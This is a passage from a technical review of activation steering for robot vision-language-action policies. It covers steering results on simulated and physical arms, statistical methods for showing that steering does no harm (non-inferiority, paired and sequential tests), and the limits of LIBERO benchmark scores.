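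### Why was the gain larger on the physical robot?

Miao and colleagues also steered π0.5 on the DROID platform, with 15 trials for each of three tasks: fully opening a drawer, latching a microwave door and putting a toy duck inside a cabinet. COAST raised the average success rate by 40 percentage points, or about 18 extra successes in 45 trials. The drawer task improved most. For the microwave task, the researchers had only one successful rollout to fit the filter to, but the steered arm still succeeded in about 46% of trials.

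The larger gain on hardware doesn't show that COAST works better there than in simulation. The 20-point average for simulation includes policies that gained less than π0.5, which improved by 37 points on LIBERO. The hardware tasks were also different, and nobody had fine-tuned the robot's policy on demonstrations of them, so it may have had more room to improve. A policy that already succeeds 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points. With only 45 trials per policy, a measured gain of 40 points is compatible with a true gain of roughly 20 to 60, assuming the trials are independent.

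On the robot, the researchers compared COAST with unsteered π0.5, π0-FAST and GR00T, but not with a random filter or an added vector. The trials are therefore good evidence that steering helped, but weaker evidence that it helped because of the particular directions COAST uses.

The delay steering adds may be a small drawback on a real arm. In the researchers' timing test, COAST lengthened each call to π0.5 from 127 to 158 milliseconds. Adding a single vector instead took just as long, so most of the delay probably came from the software that intercepts the activations.

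### Redirecting the robot to another object

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* compares blocks of three directions with single-direction SAE features for redirecting the robot to an object its instruction doesn't name.

The researchers began with 52 open-loop comparisons, with the two objects at opposite ends of a table. They measured how far each edit moved the endpoint of the first predicted action chunk, relative to the effect of swapping the whole activation:

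recovery = 100 · (Δ_edit · Δ_swap) / ‖Δ_swap‖²

If the swap moves the endpoint 10 cm towards the apple and the edit moves it 8 cm in the same direction, recovery is 80%. Movement at right angles to that direction doesn't count towards recovery.

| What the edit changes | Blocks: number and recovery | SAE features: number and recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The word for the object | 2.2, 83.8% | 3.5, 81.9% |
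| Where the objects appear in the image | 20.4, 84.6% | 36.3, 97.3% |
| The target position | 1.0, 99.7% | 1.0, 98.2% |

The two kinds of feature look almost equally good for the edit to the word. The researchers then tested this edit in closed loop. They told the robot to put one object from a pair in a basket and steered it towards the other. They used three pairs and steered in both directions, with ten trials per direction, moving the objects and the basket between trials.

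| Outcome | Blocks | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the new object | 60 of 60 | 53 of 60 |
| Grasped it | 58 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
| Put it in the basket | 56 of 60 (93.3%) | 45 of 60 (75.0%) |

The open-loop score did not show this difference, possibly because it is an average. A mean recovery of 82% could come from a similar shift in every scene, or from complete redirection in most scenes and almost none in a few. In the second case, the arm will sometimes go to the wrong object. When the instruction named the towel and the SAE-feature edit targeted the mouse, the arm failed to go to the mouse in four of ten trials.

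The open-loop test also stops after one chunk. Most of the difference between the methods had appeared by the time the arm chose an object, but some appeared during the grasp or on the way to the basket. The robot has to keep pursuing the new goal after each new observation, even though its written instruction still names the old one.

Closing the loop may not explain the whole gap between the two tests, because the closed-loop trials also used a longer instruction and new features, which the researchers selected using both layouts of each pair. They don't report how often the unsteered policy put the named object in the basket, so it is unclear whether steering lowered the success rate.

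### Success at the new goal and the old one

When steering changes the goal, the tester has to change the success condition too. If the instruction names a banana and the edit points to an apple, success means the apple ends up in the basket. A simulator that still checks for the banana would count every successful redirection as a failure.

The success rate for the banana is still worth recording because it shows how often steering failed and the policy did its old task. But a fall in that rate isn't evidence of redirection, since an edit that broke the policy would also lower it. It is therefore best to report how often the robot reached the new goal, the old goal, or neither. The results for the SAE features don't distinguish the last two outcomes, so in the seven trials where the arm didn't go for the new object, the robot may have reached the old goal or neither goal.

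Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) show in *Not All Features Are Created Equal* that it is easy to mistake a repeated movement for a new goal. In a study of more than 420,000 rollouts, they recorded a policy's activations during one task and copied them into the policy at every step of another task, which had a different scene and instruction. In 99.6% of 1,968 episodes with π0.5, the policy's actions resembled the recorded task's actions more than the instructed task's.

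The corresponding figures were 52.1% for SmolVLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5. These are hard to interpret because the measure only records which of two tasks the actions resemble more. A policy that ignored the copied activations would score close to zero, but one whose movements resembled neither task might score about 50%, so the lower figures could reflect disrupted movement as much as partial redirection.

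On a physical UR10e arm, copying in activations recorded during another task made the robot switch to that task in all 26 rollouts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. It never switched without the copied activations or with a random edit. The researchers then moved the recorded object by 10 to 15 cm. In all 50 rollouts, the arm went to the object's old position and either grasped whatever block was there or closed its gripper on nothing. Scoring only which way the arm moved would have counted these rollouts as successful steering.

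The edit to the object's word seems to avoid this problem, since it worked with objects in new positions. This is possibly because it changes which object the policy targets, and the policy then locates that object in the current image. Grant and colleagues instead copied activations into the action expert, where the target may already be encoded as coordinates.

### Other effects of sparse-autoencoder steering

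Swann and colleagues steered π0.5 in LIBERO with a feature that is normally active while the arm carries an object. In all three tasks they tried, the arm skipped the grasp and went straight to the destination. In one task, it also pushed the basket aside when it ran into it. The feature evidently affects behaviour, but steering with it would not have helped a user who wanted the object carried more directly, because the arm never picked it up. The researchers show trajectories and videos rather than success rates.

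The effect of an edit also depends on the layer where it is applied. When Swann and colleagues added random SAE directions at different layers, those added at the last layer of π0.5's language model produced no movement, even at high strength, while those added at the first layer of the action expert produced the largest movements. If steering a feature has no effect, the feature may still be relevant, because the tester may have chosen the wrong layer.

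Some methods lower the success rate even before any steering is applied. Grant and colleagues replaced π0.5's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction of them, without changing any feature. When they trained the autoencoder on activations averaged over the action tokens, success on LIBERO fell from 89.9% to 3.3%, although the reconstruction captured more than 95% of the variance. Swann and colleagues also trained on averaged activations, but they avoided this drop by adding a direction to the original activations instead of replacing them.

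Tests that suppress features have the same problem. According to Grant and colleagues, Jin and colleagues (2026) suppressed features linked to events in the robot's behaviour and found that OpenVLA and π0.5 succeeded less often. This suggests that the policies use those features, but many kinds of disturbance lower success. If the method passes activations through an autoencoder, the right baseline is a rollout with the same reconstruction but no features suppressed.

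## How many trials show that steering did no harm?

If a policy completes its task in 90% of rollouts, a tester needs about 445 rollouts with steering and as many without to show that steering lowers its success rate by less than 5 percentage points. That is practical in simulation, where a full LIBERO run has 2,000 rollouts, but few tests on physical robots approach 445 per condition. In *PhAIL*, a benchmark on a real Franka arm, Arkhangelskiy (2026) surveyed 13 papers that follow the field's usual practice. Most used 10 to 20 rollouts per condition, and none reported confidence intervals.

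### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two policies had the same success rate. A large p-value means that the results are compatible with no difference, but with few rollouts they may also be compatible with a large one. If the unsteered policy succeeds in 9 of 10 rollouts and the steered one in 7 of 10, Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.58, so a paper could truthfully report "no significant difference" even though the observed success rate fell by 20 percentage points.

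Even 100 rollouts per condition may be too few. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) had a real robot arm put a carrot on a plate. It succeeded in 68% of 100 rollouts, and in 59% of another 100 in which distracting objects were more common. None of their tests could distinguish the two rates. They estimate that if these were the true rates, a reliable comparison would need to allow for about 500 rollouts per condition.

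A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that steering costs at least some margin δ, fixed in advance, and the results have to rule this out. If p̂ᵤ and p̂ₛ are the observed success rates without and with steering, and each policy has n rollouts, the lower confidence bound on the change is

L = p̂ₛ − p̂ᵤ − 1.645 · √[(p̂ₛ(1 − p̂ₛ) + p̂ᵤ(1 − p̂ᵤ)) / n]

A steered policy passes if L is above −δ. With the factor 1.645, a policy whose true loss is δ has about a 5% chance of passing. In every row of the table, the observed loss is 2 points and the margin δ is 5 points.

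| Unsteered successes | Steered successes | Significant difference? | Lower bound L | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 of 50 | 44 of 50 | No (p = 0.75) | −12.3 points | No |
| 405 of 450 | 396 of 450 | No (p = 0.34) | −5.4 points | No |
| 1,800 of 2,000 | 1,760 of 2,000 | Yes (p = 0.04) | −3.6 points | Yes |

Steering does measurable harm in the last row, but the harm is smaller than the margin. No harm was detected in the first row only because the test had too few trials to detect any but a large effect.

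The number of rollouts needed per policy is approximately

n = (1.645 + 0.842)² · 2p(1 − p) / δ²

where p is the success rate of both policies, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of passing if steering really does no harm. With p = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, this is 6.18 × 0.18 / 0.0025 = 445.

| Success rate | 10-point margin | 5-point margin | 2-point margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 59 | 235 | 1,470 |
| 90% | 111 | 445 | 2,780 |
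| 70% | 260 | 1,040 | 6,490 |
| 50% | 309 | 1,240 | 7,730 |

These figures are optimistic, because most edits probably do some harm. If steering lowers success from 90% to 88%, showing that the drop is smaller than 5 points takes about 1,340 rollouts per policy. Buurmeijer and colleagues' hardware tests used fifty rollouts per method, which is enough only for a margin of about 15 points.

The right margin depends on how serious a failure would be. A tester can make almost anything pass by choosing the margin after seeing the results, or by trying many settings and reporting whichever passes. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026), which looks for the least information that robots in a team need to exchange, deals with both problems. It fixes a 5-point margin, tests the promising candidates on fresh scenarios and tightens the bound to allow for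 the number of candidates. A study that tries six steering strengths could use the same method.

### What a perfect score leaves open

The formula for L fails when a success rate is close to 0 or 100%. For a policy that succeeds 50 times out of 50, it estimates no uncertainty at all. An exact binomial interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, avoids this by working directly with the probabilities of each count. If a tester sees no violations in n rollouts, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the violation rate is the rate v at which such a clean record would still have a 5% chance:

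(1 − v)ⁿ = 0.05, so v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In the blender test, Buurmeijer and colleagues' steered arm chose the banana over the metal fork in all 50 rollouts. At 95% confidence, this result doesn't rule out an arm that picks up the fork in 5.8% of attempts, or about once in 17. Showing at the same confidence that the rate is below 1% would take 299 rollouts without a violation, and showing that it is below 0.1% would take 2,995.

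The table gives two-sided 95% intervals for some of the hardware results, each from 50 rollouts.

| Result | Observed | Exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| Handle grasps, unsteered | 14% | 5.8–26.7% |
| Handle grasps, prompting | 46% | 31.8–60.7% |
| Handle grasps, observer | 74% | 59.7–85.4% |
| Banana chosen, observer | 100% | 92.9–100% |

The observer clearly did better than the unsteered policy. It also did better than prompting. Their intervals overlap slightly, but comparing the two directly gives a p-value below 0.01, so overlapping intervals are a poor test of whether two policies differ.

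The claim that steering preserved task performance has weaker support. All methods grasped the mug every time, but ruling out a 5% failure rate with 95% confidence takes 59 rollouts without a failure, and the paper ran 50. For the simulated lift limits, the paper plots variation between tasks but gives no confidence interval or test for the change in success.

Statistical intervals do not account for mistakes in scoring. *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (Toyota Research Institute's LBM team, 2025) reports that a second group of people checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 real rollouts and disagreed with the first group about success in 2.3% of those checked. That rate is not negligible when the margin is 5 points.

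### Starting both policies from the same state

Some starting states are harder than others. If each policy gets its own random selection, one may be luckier. A paired design removes this source of noise by running both policies from every starting state. The tester then counts four kinds of pair, as in this invented example with 500 starting states:

| | Steered succeeds | Steered fails |
|---|---|---|
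| **Unsteered succeeds** | 425 | 25 |
| **Unsteered fails** | 15 | 35 |

The unsteered policy succeeds in 450 rollouts (90%) and the steered one in 440 (88%). Only the 40 pairs with different outcomes bear on which policy is better. McNemar's test asks whether they split more unevenly than fair coin tosses would. With b = 25 and c = 15, the usual approximation is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 81/40 = 2.03

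which gives p = 0.15. Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Geometric Foundation Models on Vision-Language-Action Models*, use this version when at least 25 pairs differ, and otherwise calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly. If nine pairs differ and split 8 to 1, for instance, p = 2 × (1 + 9)/2⁹ = 0.039.

McNemar's test looks for a difference, so it can't show that steering did no harm. For that, the tester needs a lower bound on the paired change:

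L = (c − b)/n − 1.645 · √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

Here L is −4.1 points, so steering passes when the allowed margin is 5 points. If the same successes had come from unpaired rollouts, L would be −5.3 points and steering would fail.

Pairing helps more when the two policies' outcomes differ in fewer pairs. If they differ in a share ψ of pairs and steering does no harm on average, about 6.18 · ψ/δ² pairs are needed, where δ is the margin. With a 5-point margin, that is 198 pairs for ψ = 8% and 445 for ψ = 18%. If both policies succeed 90% of the time and their outcomes are unrelated, the outcomes differ in 18% of pairs, so pairing gains nothing.

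The number of matched pairs needed to detect a difference between policies depends just as much on how often they disagree. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, calculates that 57 pairs can reveal a 20-point difference. By the standard formula, this holds if the policies disagree in about 30% of pairs, but if they disagree in 50%, it takes 96 pairs. Arkhangelskiy estimates that detecting a 5-point difference takes 600 to 1,500 pairs. Large differences can be detected with few pairs. In *SuperSuit* (2026), which concerns an interface for controlling mobile robots, one version of a policy succeeded in 8 of 20 matched real scenes and another in 1 of 20, and an exact McNemar test detected the difference.

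Pairing loses much of its value if the policy's own randomness decides the outcome. Yang and colleagues measured this randomness with GR00T N1.5 on a RoboCasa task. They kept five scenes fixed, varied only the action expert's starting noise, ran ten rollouts per scene and repeated the test ten times. For one version of the policy, the success rate ranged from 12% to 28% across the ten repeats. With 100 rollouts per scene, it ranged from 19.6% to 22.6%.

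A tester can find out how much pairing will help by running the unsteered policy twice from each state. Suppose the policy succeeds 90% of the time overall. If its chance of success is 90% from every state, the two runs will disagree in 18% of pairs. If it always succeeds from 80% of the states and succeeds half the time from the rest, they will disagree in only 10%.

Giving the steered and unsteered policies the same noise helps at first. But once steering has moved the arm, the same random numbers act on different observations, and the outcomes diverge. Rejection sampling also draws more random numbers per call, so the two policies stop receiving the same noise unless the tester resets the generator before each call. Using a single fixed seed for every trial makes the test repeatable, but the result still depends on which seed the tester chose. It is better to pick a new seed for each pair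 of trials and use it for both policies.

The Toyota team overlaid the camera's current view on an image of the desired scene to help operators recreate starting states on a physical robot. They tested every policy from one starting state before moving to the next. Small errors in placement weaken the pairing, but the comparison remains fair as long as the errors don't favour one policy.

### Counting independent observations

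All these calculations assume that the rollouts, or pairs of rollouts, are independent. Treating related observations as independent, known as pseudo-replication, makes results look more certain than they are.

In one of Snyder and colleagues' tests, for example, 50 rollouts of a towel-folding policy consisted of five starting states repeated ten times each. Yang and colleagues' 75 trials per RoboCasa task were 15 runs of each of five episodes. If m rollouts share a starting state and their outcomes have a correlation of ρ, then n rollouts are worth about

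n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With ρ = 0.3, fifty rollouts from five states are worth about 14. They may measure performance from those five states well, but they don't show much about a sixth.

Tasks raise the same problem. A tester who only wants to know about the ten tasks in a LIBERO suite can treat them as fixed and run each one many times. A claim about tasks in general rests on a sample of ten, however many rollouts each has. Suppose the average change over ten tasks is −2 points and the changes have a standard deviation of 6. The standard error is 6/√10 = 1.9 points, and the lower bound, using the t-distribution for ten values, is

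−2 − 1.83 × 1.9 = −5.5 points

Steering fails with a 5-point margin, and if the variation reflects real differences between tasks, more rollouts of the same ten won't help.

An average can also hide a large drop on one task. If steering cuts success on one of ten tasks from 90% to 50% and leaves the other nine unchanged, the average falls by only 4 points. With enough rollouts, steering would still pass a test that allows a 5-point drop, so evaluations should report per-task results as well as the average.

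In *PhAIL*, the robot moves several objects in each episode. Arkhangelskiy calculates confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the recorded results and recalculates the score. The bootstrap draws whole episodes rather than single movements, because movements in the same episode share an initial scene, and treating them as independent would make the intervals too narrow. The same method works for tests of steering, by resampling whole starting states or tasks instead of episodes.

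Consecutive time steps are even more closely related. Counting them separately may explain how Häon and colleagues got p < 0.001 with an effect size of only 0.091 in magnitude when they compared "fast" and "slow" neurons. In a paired t-test, which they used, the statistic is t = d · √n, where d is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. For p < 0.001, t has to be at least about 3.29, so

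n ≥ (3.29 / 0.091)² ≈ 1,307 pairs

With the 100 rollouts in each configuration (ten per task), t would be 0.91 and p would be 0.37. The appendix does not state what counted as one observation. The paper mentions ten matched comparisons, but two group sizes and six strengths make twelve settings. If the ten comparisons are the ten tasks, each would have at most 120 pairs of rollouts, which is still far too few.

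Counting each time step as an observation would give a large enough sample, since three LIBERO-Long rollouts that reach the usual limit contain 1,560 steps. But an arm that is moving fast at one step will usually still be moving fast a twentieth of a second later, so the steps are far from independent. Alternatively, the effect size may have been calculated with the ordinary standard deviation instead of the standard deviation of the differences. With 100 pairs, the reported p-value would then require a correlation of about 0.96 between the fast and slow rollouts, which seems unlikely for arms that move differently. Averaging the movement within each rollout and then comparing one number per rollout would settle the question.

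### Variation between seeds

Papers often report the spread of results across "seeds", but the word has several meanings. In *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026), a seed controls the simulator's resets, the order of tasks and the policy's random sampling. Three seeds give 6,000 LIBERO rollouts, but all three use the same saved starting states, so the paper warns against reading their spread as a confidence interval.

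Other papers retrain the policy with each seed. *Physical Time as a Missing Dimension of Robot Policy Memory Dynamics* (2026) reports both the spread across three training seeds and confidence intervals for the rollouts. One of its policies scored 89.1% on LIBERO-Long, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across seeds. At that success rate, random variation in 500 independent rollouts would alone produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points. The smaller spread may be chance, with only three values, or may arise because all three versions started from the same states. The reported "± 0.4" greatly understates how much the score could change with new starting states.

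Retraining affected scores more in *What Makes an Efficient VLA?* (2026). On LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, one design scored 77.2% to 80.0% across five training seeds, and another scored 75.5% to 79.0%. The ranges overlap, but comparing the designs seed by seed shows that the first scored higher every time, by 0.5 to 1.7 points.

Steered and unsteered policies normally share the same weights, so training luck affects both. But steering also requires fitting an observer, autoencoder or controller, and a second fit may produce a different edit. Testing one fitted observer shows whether that observer did harm, but judging the method requires refitting it several times on different rollouts.

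### Stopping early

If evaluators check the results after every few rollouts on a physical robot and stop once the difference is significant, an ordinary test gives more false alarms, because random variation could produce a significant result at each check. A sequential test accounts for the repeated checks.

Snyder and colleagues' method, STEP, requires the tester to set a maximum number of rollouts and an acceptable false-alarm rate, such as 5%. It spreads this rate evenly over the possible stopping points and calculates in advance which success counts justify stopping at each one. The table shows when STEP stopped. The simulated tests allowed a false-alarm rate of only 1%.

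| Task | Success rates | Maximum per policy | Stopped after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean up a spill, real arm | 28% and 80% | 50 | 8 |
| Fold a towel, real arm | 56% and 92% | 50 | 19 |
| Put a carrot on a plate, real arm | 68% and 76% | 100 | No decision |
| Put an eggplant in a basket, simulated | 40% and 56% | 500 | 131 |
| Stack a cube, simulated | 0% and 3% | 500 | 225 |

Setting a high maximum adds few rollouts. When the researchers raised it from 50 to 500 for the towel task, STEP stopped after 23 rollouts per policy instead of 19. STEP is therefore a good way to reject a steering edit that badly damages task performance, but a result of "no decision" is not evidence that the edit is harmless.

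Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, developed a second method, N-SCORE, that also accepts partial credit. It keeps a running score X, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of rollouts:

new X = old X · (1 + ξ · (r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the two policies' results, from 0 to 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method sets before each pair. If the first policy is no better than the second, X has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the tester can stop when X reaches 20 and conclude that the first policy is better. On hardware results from the Toyota study, N-SCORE with partial credit needed 286 rollouts, compared with 376 for STEP and 500 for the original fixed design. But with partial credit, the test compares average progress rather than success rates.

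A tester could turn this into a non-inferiority test by replacing r₁ − r₀ with r₁ − r₀ + δ, where δ is the margin and r₁ is the steered policy's result. With δ = 0.05 and ξ fixed at 0.5, a pair with equal outcomes multiplies X by 1.025. The factor is 1.525 if only the steered policy succeeds and 0.525 if only the unsteered one does. If steering does no harm and their outcomes differ in 8% of pairs, X reaches 20 after about 220 pairs on average. The fixed design needs a similar number, 198, but here the tester can check X after every pair.

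### Bayesian comparison

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the harm is below the margin, which is closer to what a user wants to know. The tester starts with a prior, a distribution over the success rates that are plausible before the test, and updates it with the results. The Toyota team used a uniform prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 100% as equally plausible. After s successes and f failures, the updated distribution is Beta(s + 1, f + 1).

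Under this prior, if the unsteered policy succeeds in 45 of 50 rollouts and the steered policy in 44, the probability that steering lowers the success rate by less than 5 percentage points, if at all, is roughly 70%. The probability is about 92% with 405 and 396 successes in 450 rollouts each, and about 99.9% with 1,800 and 1,760 in 2,000. The 70% figure is more informative than "no significant difference", but a user might not want to rely on it for a robot that handles hot coffee. With few rollouts, the probability also depends on the prior, and a uniform prior is unrealistic for a policy that has already succeeded thousands of times.

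The Toyota team used these distributions to show uncertainty, and sequential tests to decide which policies differed in success rate. They compared policies pretrained on many tasks with policies trained on one, using 50 real rollouts per task and policy. On five difficult real tasks, success rates differed significantly in only two, while the average share of the task completed differed in four. The team had aimed for tasks with success rates of around 50%, to leave room for differences in either direction. Showing that steering did no harm takes the most rollouts on such tasks. With a 5-point margin and no pairing, it takes about 1,240 rollouts per policy, compared with 445 at a success rate of 90%.

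## What does a LIBERO score leave out?

A LIBERO score shows how often a policy completes tasks it was trained on, in scenes almost identical to those in its training data. A policy can score well by repeating memorised movements, without locating the object or using the instruction. The score also doesn't measure how hard the arm presses or what it knocks over. Recent policies score so close to 100% that there is little room to measure improvement.

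### Memorised movements

In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that LIBERO's test tasks have the same instructions, objects, surroundings and success conditions as its training tasks. Only the objects' starting positions differ, by amounts a person can hardly see. To find out what policies learn under these conditions, they altered a task in which the robot puts a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the arm grasped the soup. When they removed the bottle, the arm made the same grasping movement where the bottle usually stands. When they replaced the instruction with random letters, the arm still reached for the salad dressing.

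OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once an object was moved more than 0.2 units from its usual position (probably 20 cm, since the simulator normally measures in metres). π0.5 still sometimes succeeded with shifts of up to about 0.4 units.

Memorisation can make a steering method look ineffective. If the scene alone determines the movement, an edit can change the network's representation of "apple" or "low" without changing the arm's path. Memorisation can also make a method look harmful, because an edit may push the arm into positions the policy never learned to continue from. The rollout then fails partly because the training data was narrow, and another policy might have completed the task with the same edit.

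Fixed scenes can also make steering look safer than it is. In LIBERO, the bowl is always roughly where it was in training, so an arm that steering has pushed aside only has to return to a familiar route. Buurmeijer and colleagues found that π0.5 recovered from about a second of height or speed steering in the standard LIBERO-Spatial scenes. It might recover less often if the bowl were moved.

### How policies cope with changed scenes

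*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change to LIBERO's scenes and instructions. The table gives success rates (%) for four of these policies that also appear in steering studies.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 76.5 | 97.1 | 94.2 | 85.5 |
| Camera viewpoint | 1.1 | 59.7 | 15.8 | 66.4 |
| Robot's starting pose | 4.1 | 37.2 | 6.6 | 24.8 |
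| Wording of the instruction | 26.8 | 81.5 | 61.0 | 63.3 |
| Lighting | 4.4 | 85.8 | 79.6 | 73.0 |
| Background textures | 25.3 | 92.4 | 78.5 | 67.7 |
| Image noise | 19.3 | 76.7 | 79.4 | 75.8 |
| Object layout | 31.6 | 77.1 | 70.4 | 70.3 |

The starting pose matters most for steering, because an edit that holds the arm high or to one side also puts it in poses that are missing from the demonstrations. π0 completed 94.2% of its rollouts from the usual pose and 6.6% from altered ones. Several policies, including π0 and π0-FAST, coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target had moved, a difference that the average for object layout doesn't show.

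Changes also did more damage together than their separate effects would predict. If new lighting leaves 90% of the usual successes and a new camera angle leaves 60%, independent effects would leave 54%. Fei and colleagues ran OpenVLA-OFT 2,000 times with each pair of changes they studied and consistently found fewer successes than this calculation predicts. An edit that seems harmless in the standard scenes could therefore do more harm when the lighting or camera also differs, although these tests did not include steering.

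Newer policies handle most of these changes better. Fei and colleagues used the changes to build a benchmark of 10,030 task variants. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that π0.5 loses only 11.2 points on it. The policy in *ΔWAM* (2026) scores 87.8% overall and 96.2% with altered starting poses. A policy in *RoboSeed* (2026) completes 96.75% of ordinary LIBERO rollouts and, without further training, 80.03% of the variants.

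The changes in LIBERO-PRO are harder because some of them require a different movement. Zhou and colleagues restyled the objects, swapped their positions, reworded the instruction, gave a new task in a familiar scene or changed the surroundings. The table gives percentage success rates for the first four changes. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) tests a VLA. Tang and colleagues' model is a general reasoning model with 27 billion parameters that reasons in words before each move. It learned to control the robot by trial and error in LIBERO, without demonstrations.

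| What changed | π0.5 | *HABILIS Brain 0* | Tang and colleagues' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 96.9 | – | 74.4 |
| Wording of the instruction | 95.8 | 93.0 | 73.3 |
| Appearance of the objects | 96.0 | 71.9 | 60.2 |
| Positions of the objects | 20.8 | 18.1 | 57.5 |
| The task, in the same scene | 0.75 | 21.5 | 57.4 |

π0.5 is almost perfect as long as the movement it learned is still correct, and it mostly fails when the movement has to change. Given a new task in a familiar scene, it tends to carry out the old one. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes the same failure in another policy. The reasoning model scores 22 points lower than π0.5 on standard LIBERO but completes far more of the new tasks. Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning about the task, rather than imitating demonstrations, may explain this. The two policies also differ in size and in the model they started from, so the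 comparison can't isolate the cause.

Extra training can raise scores on these benchmarks too. *Video Prediction Policy 2* (Guo, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports 45.0% on LIBERO-PRO's task and position changes, compared with 11.0% for π0.5, but only after further training aimed at the benchmark. Fei and colleagues fine-tuned a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 demonstrations from varied scenes. Its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with new camera viewpoints, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% from new starting poses. More varied images evidently did little to teach the policy how to move from an unfamiliar position, which a steered arm needs to do.

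### Changing the instruction but not the scene

Changing the instruction while leaving the scene unchanged tests whether the instruction controls the robot. Jiang and colleagues did this in LIBERO-Object, where each scene contains six objects. They asked for an object other than the usual one, always one that the robot could see and reach. π0.5 went for the requested object in 13.0% of rollouts and for the usual object in 86.5%. The other three policies, GR00T N1.7 and two built on video-prediction models, went for the usual object in at least 96% of rollouts.

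Linear probes, which work like the observers used for steering, identified the requested object from the networks' activations with high accuracy, even though that object rarely determined what the robot did.

Hou and Zhao (2026), in *LangGap*, wrote 59 new tasks for existing LIBERO scenes and ran π0.5 twenty times on each. If several tasks share a scene, a policy that ignores the instruction can complete only one of them. π0.5 succeeded in 93.8% of rollouts on the original tasks and 21.4% on the new ones:

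| What the new instruction changed | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| The object to pick up | 223 of 760 | 29.3% |
| The place to put it | 0 of 260 | 0% |
| The description of which identical object to take | 11 of 100 | 11.0% |
| The action, such as opening a drawer | 19 of 60 | 31.7% |

When Hou and Zhao trained a policy on one new task, success on that task rose from 3.75% to 90%. Training on five new tasks and one original task raised average success on the new ones from 0% to 28%. But when they trained on the same five and all forty original tasks, success on the new ones was only 4%. Data with one task per scene seems to dilute what the policy learns from varied instructions.

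In *Seeing Is Not Reaching*, Zhang, Li and colleagues found that policies can fail in different ways. They recorded where the gripper first closed in five LIBERO-Object tasks. When they asked for a different object, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went to where the scene's usual target stood, so the instruction had almost no effect. π0, π0-FAST and usually π0.5 did respond to the instruction, but they went to where the requested object had stood in its own training scenes.

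This seems to conflict with Jiang and colleagues' finding that π0.5 mostly went for the scene's usual object. The results may differ because Jiang and colleagues recorded which object the arm approached, while Zhang, Li and colleagues recorded where it went. If the usual object stands where the requested object stood during training, an arm heading for the remembered location will pick up the usual object. The studies may also have used different versions of π0.5.

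Zhang, Li and colleagues then looked for the cause inside π0.5. Information from the instruction can reach the action expert directly from the words or through the image tokens. The image route helps the policy find the object in the current scene. In 200 rollouts with swapped objects, π0.5 reached the moved object 29 times. This fell to 0 when they blocked the image route and rose to 64 when they blocked the direct route, so the direct route was pulling the arm back to the old location.

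They turned this result into a steering method. Let v be the direction of change that the action expert computes while it generates an action. The method also computes this direction with each route blocked, which gives the contribution of the route through the image, v_g, and of the direct route, v_d. The policy then follows

v + a · v_g − b · v_d

where a and b set how much to strengthen the first route and weaken the second. On LIBERO-PRO's Object suite with swapped positions, this raised task success from 16.6% to 40.8%. The standard scenes could hardly have revealed the benefit. There, π0.5 reached the right object in 199 of 200 rollouts even with the direct route blocked, because both routes led to the same place.

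### Why prompting may do badly in LIBERO

Most LIBERO scenes come with one task, so a policy can learn to do without the instruction, which leaves prompting with little effect. Fei and colleagues found that OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on LIBERO-Object with no instruction at all. Jiang and colleagues replaced the object names with random nouns or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and measured how often π0.5 still completed the original task:

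| Suite | Original instruction | Random nouns | Random sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-Spatial | 98.8% | 99.0% | 66.4% |
| LIBERO-Object | 98.2% | 96.6% | 64.9% |
| LIBERO-Goal | 98.0% | 81.5% | 11.7% |
| LIBERO-Long | 92.4% | 94.2% | 78.6% |

The policy depended on the instruction most in LIBERO-Goal, where ten tasks share one layout and the image can't show which one to do. The instruction had some effect in the other suites too, since an unrelated sentence lowered success. But π0.5's success hardly depended on the right object names, so a user who adds "keep low" to an instruction has little reason to expect such a policy to follow it.

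A steering method may therefore beat prompting in LIBERO partly because the benchmark makes prompting ineffective. An edit to the action expert doesn't depend on how the policy uses language, so its advantage in LIBERO could shrink with a policy that follows instructions well. Buurmeijer and colleagues' mug test on the DROID platform gives a hint of this. The policy's training data was far more varied there, and prompting roughly tripled the share of handle grasps, although the observer did better still.

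The problem can persist on a physical robot. When Jiang and colleagues repeated their test in six real scenes, π0.5 completed the requested task in 5.8% of rollouts and the original task in 74.2%. Before using prompting as a baseline, a tester can ask the policy for a different object in the same scene. If the policy still fetches the usual object, a failed prompt about height or grasp is weak evidence about prompting in general.

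### Scores near 100% and partly trained policies

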